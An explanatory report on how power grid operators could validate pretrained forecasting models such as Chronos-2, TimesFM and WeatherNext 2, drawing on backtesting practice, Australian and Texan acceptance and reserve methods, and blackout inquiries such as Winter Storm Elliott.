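# Validating pretrained forecasting models before they inform power grid operations

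## How forecasts steer a power grid, and what a pretrained forecaster is

An electric grid stores little of the energy it carries, so generation has to match demand from second to second. On a transmission grid, the system operator keeps the two in balance. Many large power plants need hours to start, so the operator works from forecasts. These forecasts cover electricity demand (called load), wind and solar output, and net load, which is demand minus wind and solar output. All the other plants together have to cover the net load.

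Forecasting teams have traditionally built these models for one grid at a time, from that grid's own records. Technology companies now offer an alternative called a pretrained forecaster. The developer trains the model in advance on large amounts of data from many sources, and a user then applies it to a grid it was not built for. Some pretrained forecasters are time series foundation models, which predict future values of a series from its past values. Others are AI weather models, which predict the weather that drives demand and wind and solar output. Pretrained forecasters need little or no local training, but nobody can tell from inspecting them how they reach a forecast. An operator who wants to use one must decide what evidence would justify letting it influence which plants run and how much spare capacity to keep ready.

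### One operating day

Planning for a cold Wednesday in January, for example, begins about a week earlier. The operator uses long-range forecasts to judge whether a plant can stay closed for maintenance, and the owners of slow-starting plants decide whether to arrange fuel and crews.

On Tuesday the operator, or the market it runs, sets the day-ahead commitment, an hourly schedule of which plants will run on Wednesday and roughly how much each will produce. The demand forecast matters a lot here because a large steam plant left off the schedule may not be able to start in time for Wednesday's breakfast peak. The operator also sets the operating reserve, the spare capacity it holds ready to cover forecast errors and sudden plant failures, and commonly sizes it from the errors of past forecasts.

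Through the night, forecasts are updated with new weather data and meter readings. If the forecast for Wednesday's evening peak rises, the operator can still start fast gas turbines, hold batteries in reserve, buy from neighbouring grids or pay large customers to cut their use. In the last stage, real-time dispatch, software recalculates every few minutes how much each running plant should produce, and automatic controls correct for the remaining error.

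Each stage leaves fewer and more expensive ways to correct a mistake, so the direction of a forecast error matters as much as its size. If a demand forecast is too high, the operator starts plants that nobody needed and pays for the start-ups and some wasted fuel, but loses nothing more. If it is too low, the operator has to find the missing power late, from expensive fast-starting plants or from neighbouring grids that may be short themselves. When those run out, it has to resort to load shedding, which means deliberately cutting off customers to keep the grid in balance. *Time Series Foundation Models for Energy Load Forecasting on Consumer Hardware* (Simeone, 2026) describes the same consequences. They are reversed for wind and solar, where a forecast that is too high leaves the operator short of power.

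At a briefing hosted by Google Cloud in September 2026, Tami Wilson, chief financial officer of Santee Cooper, South Carolina's state-owned power and water utility, estimated that one degree of error in the temperature forecast moves the utility's demand by about 100 MW, according to the trade publication Utility Dive. Power Magazine's *NextEra, Santee Cooper Point to Real Dollar Savings From AI Deployments* reports that on the coldest winter day, one degree can cost up to $100,000 an hour on the spot market. Together the figures imply a cost of about $1,000 for each missing megawatt-hour, while the fuel to generate one at a gas plant typically costs some tens of dollars. Wilson was describing the worst day of the year, at an event meant to promote a forecasting product, so $100,000 is a ceiling and not a typical cost. The gap between the spot price and the fuel cost is still real, and any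 utility that has bought power in a cold snap will recognise it.

### How to score a forecast

Three measures recur in the evidence on pretrained forecasters. An invented evening on a small grid is enough to define them.

| Hour | Forecast (MW) | 90% range (MW) | Actual (MW) | Miss (MW) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 17:00 | 980 | 940–1,020 | 1,000 | 20 |
| 18:00 | 1,120 | 1,070–1,170 | 1,100 | 20 |
| 19:00 | 1,150 | 1,110–1,190 | 1,200 | 50 |
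| 20:00 | 1,140 | 1,080–1,200 | 1,150 | 10 |

The mean absolute error (MAE) is the average size of the forecast errors. If the sizes of four hourly errors add up to 100 MW, the MAE is 25 MW. Dividing the MAE by capacity or another stated base gives the normalized MAE (nMAE), which allows comparison between grids of different sizes.

MASE, the mean absolute scaled error, compares the model's error with that of a simple rule, such as "the same as this hour last week". If this rule missed by 50 MW on average over the history supplied to the model, the MASE is 25 / 50 = 0.5. A MASE below 1 does not guarantee that the model beats the rule, although it is conventionally read that way, because the model's error is measured over the forecast hours and the rule's error over the earlier history. The rule itself need not score exactly 1 over the forecast hours. In Simeone's test on Texas demand, repeating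 last week scored between 0.59 and 0.75 on day-ahead forecasts, depending on the length of the history, so a model with a MASE of 0.7 could have been no better than the rule.

Coverage is the share of actual values that fall inside the forecast's stated range. Here three of the four do, so coverage is 75% rather than the intended 90%. Four hours are far too few to show that a model is unreliable, but over a year a gap of that size would matter, because an operator who trusts a range that is too narrow will hold too little reserve. Very wide ranges raise coverage, but they lead operators to hold more reserve than the grid needs.

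None of the three measures reflects the direction of an error. The 50 MW shortfall at 19:00 adds as much to the MAE as a 50 MW surplus would, but at Santee Cooper's worst-day price the shortfall would cost $50,000 and the surplus a small fraction of that.

### How a pretrained forecaster works

A conventional model is trained on the series it will forecast. An analyst fits it to several years of one grid's demand and refits it when habits or equipment change. Developers fit a pretrained forecaster once, to many unrelated series. The user then supplies recent local history and gets a forecast, without changing the model's weights (its internal numbers). Forecasting a new series this way, without any training on it, is called zero-shot use.

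Chronos-2, a model from Amazon, is a well-documented example. *Chronos-2* (Ansari, Shchur and colleagues, 2025) lists 23 real datasets in the model's training corpus. Some come from the power sector, including data from 5,560 London smart meters, 337 wind farm series, and simulated or measured electricity use in 100,000 buildings. Others record taxi trips, pedestrians, Wikipedia traffic and the load on cloud computers. The developers also added large amounts of synthetic data, made by randomly mixing trends, cycles and noise. This approach assumes that daily and weekly rhythms and sudden jumps are similar enough across fields for a model to apply what it learns in one field to another.

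To make a forecast, the software first rescales the local history by its own mean and standard deviation, which puts data from a village and a country on a similar scale. It cuts the series into short patches and turns each patch into a vector. A transformer, the type of neural network behind language models, then compares the patches with one another and with any related series the user supplies. The model forecasts all the future hours in one pass. It is small, at 120 million weights, and Simeone ran it on a laptop without a graphics processor.

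A model's context window is the amount of history it can take in at once. Chronos-2 accepts 8,192 time steps, or about 341 days of hourly data, which is slightly too short to include the same week last year. TimesFM 2.5, a Google model from September 2025, accepts 16,384 steps, or nearly two years of hourly data, according to the documentation in Hugging Face's *TimesFM 2.5* (2026). With readings every 15 minutes, each window covers a quarter as much time.

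Both models return quantiles. The 90% quantile is the level that the model expects demand to stay below nine times out of ten. Training produces it through an uneven penalty. For a quantile level *q*, an actual value *z* and a forecast *ẑ*, the loss in Ansari and colleagues is

*q* · max(*z* − *ẑ*, 0) + (1 − *q*) · max(*ẑ* − *z*, 0).

With *q* = 0.9, each megawatt of under-forecast adds 0.9 to the penalty and each megawatt of over-forecast adds 0.1. The forecast with the lowest total penalty over many cases is the level that demand exceeds one time in ten.

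An operator can also use this arithmetic to work out which quantile to plan for from the costs of being short and being over. If being short costs nine times as much as being over, the sensible level is the 90% quantile. If it costs twenty times as much, which is plausible at $1,000 a megawatt-hour, the level rises to about 95%. Chronos-2 supplies 21 quantiles, from 1% to 99%. TimesFM 2.5 supplies nine, from 10% to 90%, which don't extend far enough to cover a bad winter evening. Google Cloud's *The AI.FORECAST function*, the manual for a hosted version of TimesFM, lists a default range of 95%. A range that wide would have to come from a further calculation on the nine quantiles, and a buyer should ask what it is.

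A covariate is an input other than past values of the forecast series, such as temperature or a holiday flag. For electricity, support for covariates is a large difference between Chronos-2 and TimesFM 2.5. Chronos-2 accepts them, whether the user knows only their past values or their future values too. According to Jain and Sen's *TimesFM-3* (2026), Google's models up to and including TimesFM 2.5 used only the history of a single series. TimesFM 2.5 therefore cannot account for a cold front arriving tomorrow unless the user adds the weather in a separate step. TimesFM-3, released on August 31, 2026, accepts covariates directly.

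Ansari, Shchur and colleagues (2026), in *Chronos-2*, illustrate the gain on an electricity load series. The forecast improved when the model received past air temperature, dew temperature and air pressure, and improved most when it also received their future values. This is a single example, and in live operation tomorrow's temperature is a forecast with its own error. Chronos-2 learned to use covariates from synthetic data alone, so its training never paired a real temperature record with real demand. The model has to infer the link between cold and load from the history the user supplies.

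Fine-tuning, which means training a pretrained model further on local data, gives up some of this convenience for accuracy. In the clearest example from the 2026 manuscript, Ansari and colleagues predicted river flow in 1,582 German catchments and scored the results on a scale where 1 is perfect. Chronos-2's median score was 0.15 from past flow alone and 0.68 zero-shot with weather covariates, compared with 0.90 for a group of specialist neural networks. After fine-tuning, Chronos-2 matched the specialist networks. A grid operator would have to test whether the same holds for its own grid. Earlier zero-shot results no longer describe the model after fine-tuning, because it is in effect a new model.

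### AI weather models

WeatherNext 2, also from Google, forecasts only the weather. A utility feeds its output into a separate model of load or wind power, so an error in the final number can come from either model or from how the two are connected. Google Cloud (2026), announcing its work with Santee Cooper, says WeatherNext 2 can generate hundreds of scenarios in under a minute, for up to 15 days ahead. The utility can run the load model on each scenario to see how much demand might vary.

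Conventional weather models compute the physics of the atmosphere, while an AI weather model infers the next state from patterns in past weather, so it is unclear how it will behave in record conditions. Utility Dive reported that Raiford Smith, Google Cloud's director for the power industry, said at the September briefing that physics-based forecasts do well for 24 to 48 hours and then lose accuracy significantly. Smith has a commercial interest in this comparison. For decades, national weather services have issued physics-based forecasts that are useful well beyond two days, and a utility should compare WeatherNext 2 with the best of those.

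### What is opaque, and what is not

"Black box" is a loose description of these systems, because anyone can download the weights of Chronos-2 or TimesFM 2.5. But the individual weights have no readable meaning. In an ordinary regression, an analyst can point to one coefficient and say that a degree of cold adds 100 MW, but Chronos-2 has no such coefficient. A user can change an input and see how the forecast changes, as Ansari and colleagues did with a shop's promotion calendar. This shows how the model behaves for that input, but doesn't give a rule that will hold for the next one. Ansari and colleagues call better interpretability "essential" as such models take on a larger role in decisions, and they leave it to future work.

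Operators can see only part of what these models were trained on. Amazon's list of datasets is fairly specific. Google Research's *TimesFM 3.0 (PyTorch)*, the model card for Google's newest model, lists a public collection of series, Wikipedia page views, Google search trends, and "synthetic and augmented data", which is a very broad category. Even a complete list would not let an operator trace a forecast back to the training series that influenced it.

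Downloaded weights stay fixed until the user replaces them, but a supplier can update a hosted model without the user's involvement. Google Cloud's *The TimesFM model* presents the version inside BigQuery, its data warehouse, as a way to avoid managing a model. Google Cloud's *BigQuery release notes* (2026) state that BigQuery updates automatically and that users cannot return to an earlier version. The notes concern BigQuery as a whole, so they do not specify when the forecaster inside it changes. A utility would want its contract to specify this. The issue will matter more with TimesFM-3, because the model card puts the downloadable weights under a non-commercial licence, which pushes commercial users towards a hosted version.

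### What two utilities have said they deploy

Almost everything public about use at NextEra and Santee Cooper comes from the companies or from Google, which sells the tools. In December 2025 NextEra Energy (2025), which owns Florida's largest electric utility, announced that it would combine its own capabilities with TimesFM 2.5, WeatherNext 2 and a model of power flows to improve planning and grid management. In *Charging up*, an undated Google Cloud page, Smith writes that NextEra "is deploying" TimesFM and WeatherNext but gives no results.

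NextEra has an AI tool in production called Grid Composer, which compares manual dispatch decisions with optimised ones across the Florida fleet. NextEra also sells a version to other utilities. A NextEra executive said the dispatch and outage scheduling that Grid Composer enables saved customers more than $20 million in 2026 up to early September. But Power Magazine's account of the tool doesn't mention TimesFM or WeatherNext, so the savings are not evidence that a pretrained forecaster helps.

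Santee Cooper's case is more relevant but at an earlier stage. Google Cloud writes that the utility "is deploying" WeatherNext 2 for load forecasting, and quotes Wilson as saying that a more accurate forecast "could save millions of dollars a year". But Power Magazine reports that the utility is still working with Google to build the custom model, which is meant to account for the local climate around two large artificial lakes. None of these announcements gives forecast errors before and after adoption. According to Utility Dive, Wilson said Santee Cooper wants to automate routine work while keeping accountability and risk management with human operators.

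## How operators check load and renewable forecasts today

An operator buying a new forecast normally tests it on past data, then runs it live alongside competing forecasts, and keeps measuring its accuracy for as long as it is in use. Nobody designed these checks for pretrained forecasting models. Most measure only the size of the errors, not how the model produces its forecasts.

### Backtests and trials

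The easiest check is a backtest, in which the model forecasts past periods using only what was known at the time. The next easiest is a trial, in which several suppliers forecast the same sites over the same weeks, usually live.

The most detailed public guidance on both comes from a group of suppliers, researchers and users in the International Energy Agency's wind programme (IEA Wind). *Recommended Practices for Selecting Renewable Power Forecasting Solutions* (Möhrlen, Zack and Lerner, 2019) covers topics ranging from file formats to fraud. The group issued a second edition in 2022 with more on probabilistic forecasts. According to IEA Wind's *Recommended Practice on Renewable Energy Forecast Solution Selection*, the group is also developing a formal standard with the International Electrotechnical Commission.

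A backtest is worth little if the supplier has already seen the outcomes for the test period. Möhrlen and colleagues therefore want the buyer to hand over one stretch of history for training and test on another. They treat cheating as a normal risk, as suppliers who hold data for the test period sometimes use it. In a live trial, a supplier can skip difficult hours, because buyers often don't penalise missing forecasts. The buyer can prevent this by excluding any hour that one supplier missed from every supplier's score. A supplier can also replace an old forecast with a newer one if nobody collects the file on time, which the buyer can prevent by downloading each forecast before the period it covers.

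Möhrlen and colleagues don't recommend a single trial length. They give one month in a low-wind season as an example of bad design, and estimate that a trial takes about six months of significant staff effort even for a small portfolio. They say the trial should include weather that is hard to predict. If the trial period has none, they suggest a backtest on a period that does.

All suppliers in a trial should get the same data. Where output varies with the seasons, they should get at least twelve months of local history, although most can train reasonably well on three to six. The buyer should not supply more history than will be available in service, because machine learning models gain most from the extra data and would look better in the trial than in service. A trial with only a few months of data would probably favor a pretrained forecaster by handicapping its rivals.

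The buyer should fix the accuracy measures and selection criteria before the trial starts, because a buyer who chooses the measure afterwards can make almost any supplier win. The buyer should also score each lead time separately, since the best supplier an hour ahead may not be the best a day ahead.

Möhrlen and colleagues often advise against holding a trial. For a portfolio above 1,000 MW spread over a large area, they recommend instead comparing suppliers' methods and writing an accuracy incentive into the contract. They also advise against relying solely on a supplier with more than 30% of a regional market, because its customers' errors will coincide and raise everyone's balancing costs. For single sites, they warn against "blind" forecasts made without local measurements, since training on those measurements can cut the error by more than half. A zero-shot model receives local history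 as an input, so its forecasts are not blind in this sense, but a buyer would still need a trial to find out how much of the benefit of local training the model gets from that input.

### Shadow operation and acceptance in Australia

The Australian Energy Market Operator (AEMO) has published an unusually exact test for forecasts. Every five minutes, its dispatch software uses a forecast of how much each wind and solar farm could produce five minutes later. AEMO has its own systems for producing these forecasts, but since a trial that began in 2018, farms have been able to submit their own, often bought from a specialist supplier. AEMO's *Semi-Scheduled Generation Dispatch Self-Forecast* (2023) sets out how a farm's forecast replaces the operator's.

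AEMO expects the farm to backtest any new model before submitting it. The farm then sends its forecasts to AEMO's live system, where AEMO records them but does not use them for dispatch. This is shadow operation, in which a new forecaster runs live alongside the current one but nobody acts on its forecasts.

The first assessment comes after eight full weeks. At least 95% of the forecasts must have arrived ten seconds or more before the interval began. At least 60% of the intervals must also be usable, which excludes times when the grid held the farm's output down and no good reading of its potential output exists. For solar farms AEMO leaves out most of the night, when any forecast of zero is correct. The farm passes if

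MAE(farm) ≤ MAE(AEMO) and RMSE(farm) ≤ RMSE(AEMO).

The root mean squared error (RMSE) is the square root of the average squared error, so one very large error counts for more than several small ones. If the farm fails either half of the test, AEMO extends the window by a week and repeats the test, using at most the latest sixteen weeks.

Once a farm's forecast has passed the initial test, AEMO uses it in dispatch and retests it every week over the previous one, four and eight weeks. The weekly test is looser than the initial test, since the forecast stays in use if it matches AEMO's own over any one of those windows. If it fails all three, AEMO suppresses it and uses its own independent forecast until the farm's passes again. The control room can also suppress a farm's forecast and switch to AEMO's immediately if gross errors threaten the market or the security of the grid.

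AEMO wants reasonable assurance that a farm's forecast "will not provide materially worse inputs" than AEMO's own. It doesn't ask how the forecast works. It gives each underlying model an identification number but judges the combined forecast, so a farm can start using a new model without a separate eight-week trial. A pretrained forecaster could pass this test today on the same terms as any other model.

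Farms have done fairly well on the test. AEMO resumed suppressing failed forecasts in February 2023, after improving its own forecasts by more than 10%. WattClarity, a website that covers the Australian market, had predicted a surge of suppressions in its analysis *Delving deeper into dispatch availability self-forecasting performance*, but none came. However, WattClarity found that some farms appeared to bias their forecasts up or down to reduce their charges for frequency control. Forecasts biased this way can still pass the test, because neither MAE nor RMSE depends on the direction of an error.

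### Several forecasts at once in Texas

AEMO compares two forecasts for each farm, while the Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT), which manages about 90% of the state's load, publishes hourly load forecasts from several models and marks the one in use. Staff choose among the models as part of running the grid. In a marked-up draft of its reserve rules for 2026, ERCOT (2025) describes how staff could buy up to 1,000 MW of extra reserve when net load might exceed the forecast even "after making appropriate forecast model selection". ERCOT's public documents are much less clear about how staff make that selection.

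ERCOT's review *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025) describes two newer tools in more detail. One predicts how much energy the state's batteries hold, and the other predicts the demand of large customers who can adjust their use. Both forecast two hours, a day and a week ahead. They average the results of seven models, most of them built from decision trees, and a separate neural network adds a forecast for some extreme weather.

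Averaging forecasts helps only when the models make different mistakes. Möhrlen and colleagues argue that a buyer adding a supplier to an existing group should care more about whether its errors coincide with the others' than about its own accuracy. A pretrained forecaster could therefore be a useful addition even if it is slightly less accurate than the existing models. Operators can easily measure whether its errors differ by running it in shadow operation.

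In the same review, ERCOT attributes the slow adoption of machine learning partly to the difficulty of interpreting it. Staffing is another barrier, because ERCOT has mostly hired for power-system experience and few of its staff are ready to build such models. The models also need continuous tuning because the grid is changing quickly. A pretrained forecaster would relieve the staffing and tuning problems, but security standards limit ERCOT's use of cloud services, and suppliers offer some pretrained forecasters mainly as hosted products.

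### Published accuracy records

After a forecast is accepted, continued checks build a running record of its performance. AEMO's weekly tests produce one for each farm. In Texas, the independent market monitor's *Nodal Monthly Report* (Potomac Economics, 2026) compares the day-ahead load forecast with actual load for each hour of the day. An hourly breakdown can reveal a forecast that is regularly too low at the evening peak, which a single monthly average would hide.

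Australia's electricity rules also require AEMO to report every year on the accuracy of its longer-term forecasts, according to AEMO's *2025 Forecast Improvement Plan consultation* (2025). AEMO has had outsiders check its accuracy measures as well as its forecasts. *Review of forecast accuracy metrics for the Australian Energy Market Operator* (Bean and Ross, 2023) assessed the measures it used for energy consumption, extreme half-hourly demand and available supply.

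In Britain, forecast accuracy has affected the operator's income. Under an incentive scheme that the energy regulator Ofgem introduced in 2021, National Grid ESO, now the publicly owned National Energy System Operator, reported the average error of its day-ahead demand and wind forecasts every month. Ofgem compared these errors with a benchmark based on the operator's errors in earlier years and considered the results when setting the company's reward or penalty. A payment tied to average error gives the operator a reason to adopt a better forecasting model, but much less reason to work on rare, very large errors.

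### A large miss and its review

On August 19, 2025, a software update by a forecast supplier in Australia set the forecasts for 34 wind and solar farms to zero. The fault lasted from 11:45 to 12:15, according to AEMO's scheduling notice, quoted in *AEMO declares Scheduling Error* (McArdle, 2025). The dispatch software gave the farms a target of 0 MW and scheduled other plants to cover demand. Many of the farms kept generating as before, which left the grid with a surplus of about 1,550 MW.

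Frequency, which rises when supply exceeds demand, left its normal band at 11:52 and peaked at 50.21 Hz, above the band's upper limit of 50.15 Hz. The supplier found the fault and withdrew all its forecasts, and AEMO's systems then automatically switched back to AEMO's own forecasts. Frequency was again stable within the band after 19 minutes, according to AEMO's account in WattClarity's *AEMO frequency monitoring report provides some details of frequency event* (2025).

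AEMO kept the affected farms on its own forecasts until it was satisfied that the risk had passed, and the supplier changed how it releases software. AEMO also wrote a formal incident report and proposed that the body responsible for reliability standards consider setting a frequency standard for such events.

Accuracy tests could not have prevented this. AEMO had already accepted these forecasts for dispatch, and no one could have predicted the faulty software release from an eight-week average. The fallback ended the event because AEMO had kept its own forecasts running for every farm. The forecasts for the 34 farms failed together because they came from the same supplier, which is the risk that the 30% guideline of Möhrlen and colleagues is meant to limit. A popular pretrained forecaster could cause the same kind of joint failure even among farms that buy their forecasts from different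 companies.

### Sizing reserves from past errors

Operators also use past forecast errors to decide how much reserve to hold. For example, ERCOT sizes its regulation service, the reserve that corrects small imbalances every few seconds, using net load forecast errors from the same month of the previous two years. For each hour of the day, it calculates the 95th percentile of these errors, separately for over-forecasts and under-forecasts.

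In an invented example, a small operator has the 18:00 errors for twenty January evenings, each equal to actual net load minus the forecast. From lowest to highest, they are −180, −150, −120, −100, −80, −60, −45, −30, −20, −10, 5, 15, 30, 45, 60, 80, 110, 140, 190 and 320 MW. Nineteen of the twenty are no higher than 190 MW, so the operator holds 190 MW in reserve. On the worst evening it would have been 130 MW short and needed help from elsewhere. If it planned for the 75th percentile, it would hold only 60 MW, and the error would exceed that on five of the twenty evenings.

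Now suppose the operator switches to a forecaster that halves every error except the two largest shortfalls, which grow to 300 and 400 MW. The MAE, the usual measure, falls from about 90 MW to 67 MW. But the 95th percentile rises from 190 MW to 300 MW, so the operator needs more reserve than before, and an operator that looked only at the MAE might cut it instead. The new forecaster would narrowly fail AEMO's pass rule, because its RMSE is 119 MW, compared with 117 MW for the old one.

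Records of past errors also go out of date. As Texas adds wind and solar plants, the same percentage error produces a larger miss in megawatts, so ERCOT adds an allowance for the new capacity. Changing the forecasting model calls for a similar correction, because the recorded errors came from the old model.

In 2026, ERCOT replaced the percentile method for its slower reserves, which respond within 10 or 30 minutes. Mago (2025) presented the new calculation to ERCOT's board in *Recommendation regarding 2026 ERCOT Methodologies for Determining Minimum Ancillary Service Requirement*. It starts from net load forecast errors made 30 minutes and six hours ahead, together with sudden plant failures. It then deducts 60% of the spare capacity that has usually been available at night and 25% of that available by day. Software draws random combinations of these conditions and adjusts the reserve for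 each hour and month until the chance of running short is one in ten years. Running short means that remaining reserves fall below 3,000 MW, or below the faster reserves if those are larger, which happens well before anyone loses power.

Potomac Economics objected that ERCOT had added one cautious assumption to another. In comments attached to Mago's paper, it calculated that an average of 2.1 GW of reserves would keep the chance of load shedding to one in ten, while ERCOT proposed 5.1 GW. The choice of six-hour forecast errors alone added 1.2 GW, because errors grow with the forecast horizon. Potomac proposed three hours as a compromise. ERCOT replied that a shorter horizon would probably force it to order plants to start more often. The Texas regulator approved ERCOT's method on November 6, 2025, according to ERCOT's *2026 Minimum Monthly Ancillary Service Requirements* (2025).

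In July 2026 ERCOT announced that it had miscalculated its reserve requirements. *Discrepancy from 2026 Ancillary Services Methodology* (2026) explains that ERCOT had processed and aligned the forecast errors incorrectly, so its model assumed too little uncertainty. A corrected model would have required about 3,700 MW more reserve in an average hour. The lower requirements had been in force for nearly seven months, and ERCOT had seen no reliability problems.

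ERCOT's explanation is that the market had supplied more spare capacity than expected, partly from new batteries. The seven quiet months also lend some support to the monitor's view that the approved method requires too much. Under either explanation, they did not show that the calculation was right. According to its *2026 Minimum Monthly Ancillary Service Requirements Update* (2026), ERCOT asked the regulator for permission to keep the lower amounts for the rest of the year, with an increase from September in a limited number of mostly overnight hours.

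### What the checks assume

With all these methods, operators use a forecaster's past performance to judge its future performance. This is reasonable under four conditions, and a pretrained forecaster does not meet all of them.

Eight weeks of shadow operation test only the model that ran in those weeks, so the model has to stay the same afterwards. Analysts refit conventional models too, but the operator or its supplier decides when. Downloaded weights stay fixed, but a hosted model such as the one in BigQuery may change. AEMO's weekly tests would eventually catch a bad update, but they might not catch it soon, because a forecast needs to pass over only one of the three windows. Several good weeks before the update could keep the eight-week score acceptable for some time afterwards.

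The test period must also be new to the model. A utility that trains its own model knows which records it used and can hold others back. With a pretrained forecaster, the developer has already chosen the training data, which may include public records of the test period from the same grid or from a neighbouring grid that had the same weather. Training on test data, or on closely related data, is called contamination, and it can make a model look much more accurate in a backtest than it is. A buyer often can't rule it out from the developer's list of training data. A live trial avoids the problem because the model has to forecast demand that hasn't happened yet.

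Operators size reserves on the assumption that future forecast errors will resemble past ones. New data centres or record weather can break that assumption for any forecaster. A pretrained model, like any new forecaster, also lacks a record of live errors on the grid in question, and ERCOT's formulas require two to four years of them. An operator can use errors from a backtest instead, but if the model's training data contained the test period, those errors will be too small and the operator will hold too little reserve.

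The last condition is that somebody knows how the model was built. Möhrlen and colleagues recommend comparing suppliers' methods instead of running a trial, which assumes that suppliers can describe their methods. AEMO relies on farms to test their own new models. A company that sells forecasts from a pretrained model may have had no part in training it. If a forecast failed, the company could withdraw it as quickly as the Australian supplier did, but might not be able to find out why it failed.

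## What blackout investigations found about forecasts and models

Regulators and grid engineers usually publish a detailed inquiry after a large power failure, and six of these inquiries show how forecasts and models fail in practice. None tested a pretrained forecaster, and five of the six events happened before models such as Chronos and TimesFM were released. The inquiries cover conventional tools, so they provide only indirect evidence about pretrained models.

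The investigators found three kinds of fault. Some demand forecasts were wrong, some software relied on a model that didn't match the real network, and sometimes the information was correct but nobody acted on it.

| Event | Demand cut off | Fault in a forecast or model |
|---|---|---|
| North-eastern US and Ontario, August 14, 2003 | 61,800 MW | Network model missed lines that were out of service |
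| Arizona and Southern California, September 8, 2011 | More than 7,000 MW | Next-day studies left out neighbouring grids and lower-voltage equipment |
| California, August 14–15, 2020 | About 1,000 MW, then 500 MW | Planning target and day-ahead demand schedules too low |
| Texas and neighbouring states, February 2021 | 23,418 MW | Seasonal peak forecast too low |
| South-eastern US, December 23–24, 2022 | More than 5,400 MW | Short-term demand forecasts too low |
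| Continental Spain and Portugal, April 28, 2025 | All demand | Forecasts not among the listed causes |

### Winter Storm Elliott, December 2022

Winter Storm Elliott crossed the eastern two-thirds of the United States just before Christmas 2022. The temperature in Charleston, West Virginia, fell 42°F in six hours. FERC, the federal energy regulator, and NERC, which sets reliability standards for the North American grid, led the investigation. Their report, *Inquiry into Bulk-Power System Operations During December 2022 Winter Storm Elliott* (2023), includes the best official evidence on how demand forecasts perform in extreme weather.

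The investigators collected eight system operators' forecasts of peak demand on December 23 and 24, made four, three, two and one days ahead. Only eight of the 64 forecasts were too high. The average error was 9.88% of actual demand, while many operators normally aim for about 3% or less. All 64 forecasts were for the same storm, so they are not independent tests, but they show that forecasting teams working separately, with different models, can all be wrong in the same direction on the same day.

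PJM, whose grid stretches from New Jersey to Illinois, was the largest of the eight operators. According to its *Winter Storm Elliott Overview* (2023), PJM expected demand of 126,968 MW on December 23. Demand reached 136,010 MW that evening, so the forecast was about 9,000 MW, or 6.6%, too low. A presentation by the economist Paul Sotkiewicz includes a forecast PJM made at 05:45 on December 23, which predicted demand of 119,745 MW at 08:00 the next day. That forecast was roughly 11,000 MW, or 8.62%, too low. *Winter Storm Elliott*, a report by the consultancy ScottMadden, puts the error at Duke Energy Carolinas at around 10%.

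PJM's monthly statistics barely show its forecast errors during the December 2022 storm. *System Operations Report* (Chen, 2023) gives PJM's average error for that month as 2.08% over all hours and 2.20% at the daily peak. An error of 6.6% on one day adds only about 0.2 percentage points to a 31-day average. After the storm, the energy consultant Alison Silverstein told S&P Global that the average percentage error was "wholly inappropriate" for judging load forecasts, because the size of the large misses matters more. A buyer who looked only at the monthly average would have accepted PJM's forecasts, but scoring the coldest days separately would have revealed the problem.

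#### Why the forecasts were too low

The operators gave several explanations. Most of their models used three years of history, which contained few holiday weekends and hardly any with severe cold. Temperatures in one operator's area were three standard deviations below its normal December lows. Most operators also wrongly expected the holiday to reduce demand.

Electric heating added to the error. In very cold weather a heat pump can't keep a house warm by itself, so the house switches to resistance heating, which uses far more power. At −10°F, hourly demand can be up to four times what it is at 32°F. A model fitted to mild winters will miss this steep rise. The temperature also fell so quickly that heaters ran continuously instead of switching on and off, and demand stayed unusually high through the night.

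After the storm, some operators ran a "backcast", repeating the demand forecast with the temperatures that actually occurred. The backcasts were still wrong, so the weather forecast explained only part of the error, and the rest came from the models that turned weather into demand. An operator whose records include a comparable cold spell can run the same check on any forecasting model before using it.

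A pretrained forecaster may not solve the shortage of history, even though its training data come from many places, including cold ones, because the rise in demand on a very cold night depends on how people in the area heat their homes. A zero-shot model's only information about the area is the history it receives, which for Chronos-2 is less than a year of hourly data. If the previous winter was mild, that history would contain no example of severe cold.

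#### What helped

The utilities LG&E/KU in Kentucky and Santee Cooper in South Carolina had the lowest average forecast errors for December 24. Both had included an "adder", an extra amount of demand to allow for forecast error. An adder is a crude correction that would make most forecasts too high if it applied every day, but in this storm it worked better than the other operators' methods.

FERC and NERC also found that operators who understood their forecasting process and took part in it "performed somewhat better" than those who treated it as a "black box" service. This finding is directly relevant to opaque forecasters, but it is based on only a small number of operators in one storm, and the more engaged ones may have had larger or more experienced teams. The forecasting services were also opaque only to their customers, whereas a supplier of pretrained forecasts may not understand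 the model either.

The investigators called combining smart meter data with artificial intelligence a promising way to understand what drives demand. In their ninth recommendation, they asked operators to study what drives their load in extreme cold, examine past forecasts that were too low, and share what they learn.

#### How much of the harm came from the forecasts

The forecast errors were large, but the power plant failures were much larger. At the worst point, unplanned failures during the storm had taken 90,500 MW of generation out of service. FERC and NERC concluded that accurate load forecasts "alone could not have overcome" outages on this scale.

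PJM's most serious error was in its forecast of how many plants would run. In its own review of the storm, PJM put its operating capacity for December 23 at about 158,000 MW, which should have left a margin of about 22,000 MW even with demand 9,000 MW above the forecast. By the next morning, about 47,000 MW of generation was unavailable. This was 24% of the fleet, compared with the 5% to 10% failure rate that recent experience of bitter cold suggested. PJM still avoided load shedding, with help from emergency generation, demand reductions by large customers and reserves from its neighbours.

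Operators further south had to cut off customers. The Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA) lost more than 6,000 MW of generation between midnight and 10:31 on December 23, when it ordered cuts of over 1,500 MW. Early the next morning it ordered cuts of more than 3,000 MW. LG&E/KU cut over 300 MW on the evening of December 23, and four operators in the Carolinas together cut more than 2,000 MW on December 24. The forecast for that day by Santee Cooper, one of the four, was among the best, but the utility had lost over 800 MW of its own generation and couldn't import enough to replace it.

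Low forecasts may have contributed to some of the plant failures. Many gas plants had not arranged fuel in advance, and when operators called on them there was no gas left to buy. A higher forecast earlier in the week would have given operators a reason to call on some of these plants sooner, and might have led them to start idle plants before the cold arrived. PJM found that 70.5% of units that had not run for at least four weeks suffered an outage, compared with 45.5% of units that had run more recently. Some of this gap probably reflects the age and type of the idle plants, so starting them early would not have closed it completely.

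In their eighth recommendation, FERC and NERC therefore ask operators to consider committing plants several days ahead and to allow for uncertainty in demand, fuel and plant availability together. They give the example of the Southwest Power Pool (SPP), which runs the grid in the central United States. An SPP team sorts past errors in the load forecast, the wind forecast and plant availability by size, and works out which weather conditions go with each size. It applies the results to every hour of the next seven days and estimates how likely the errors are to coincide. Operators then receive a mid-range case and two more cautious ones. If capacity is short even in the mid-range case, a shortage is a real prospect and SPP can bring slow-starting plants online early.

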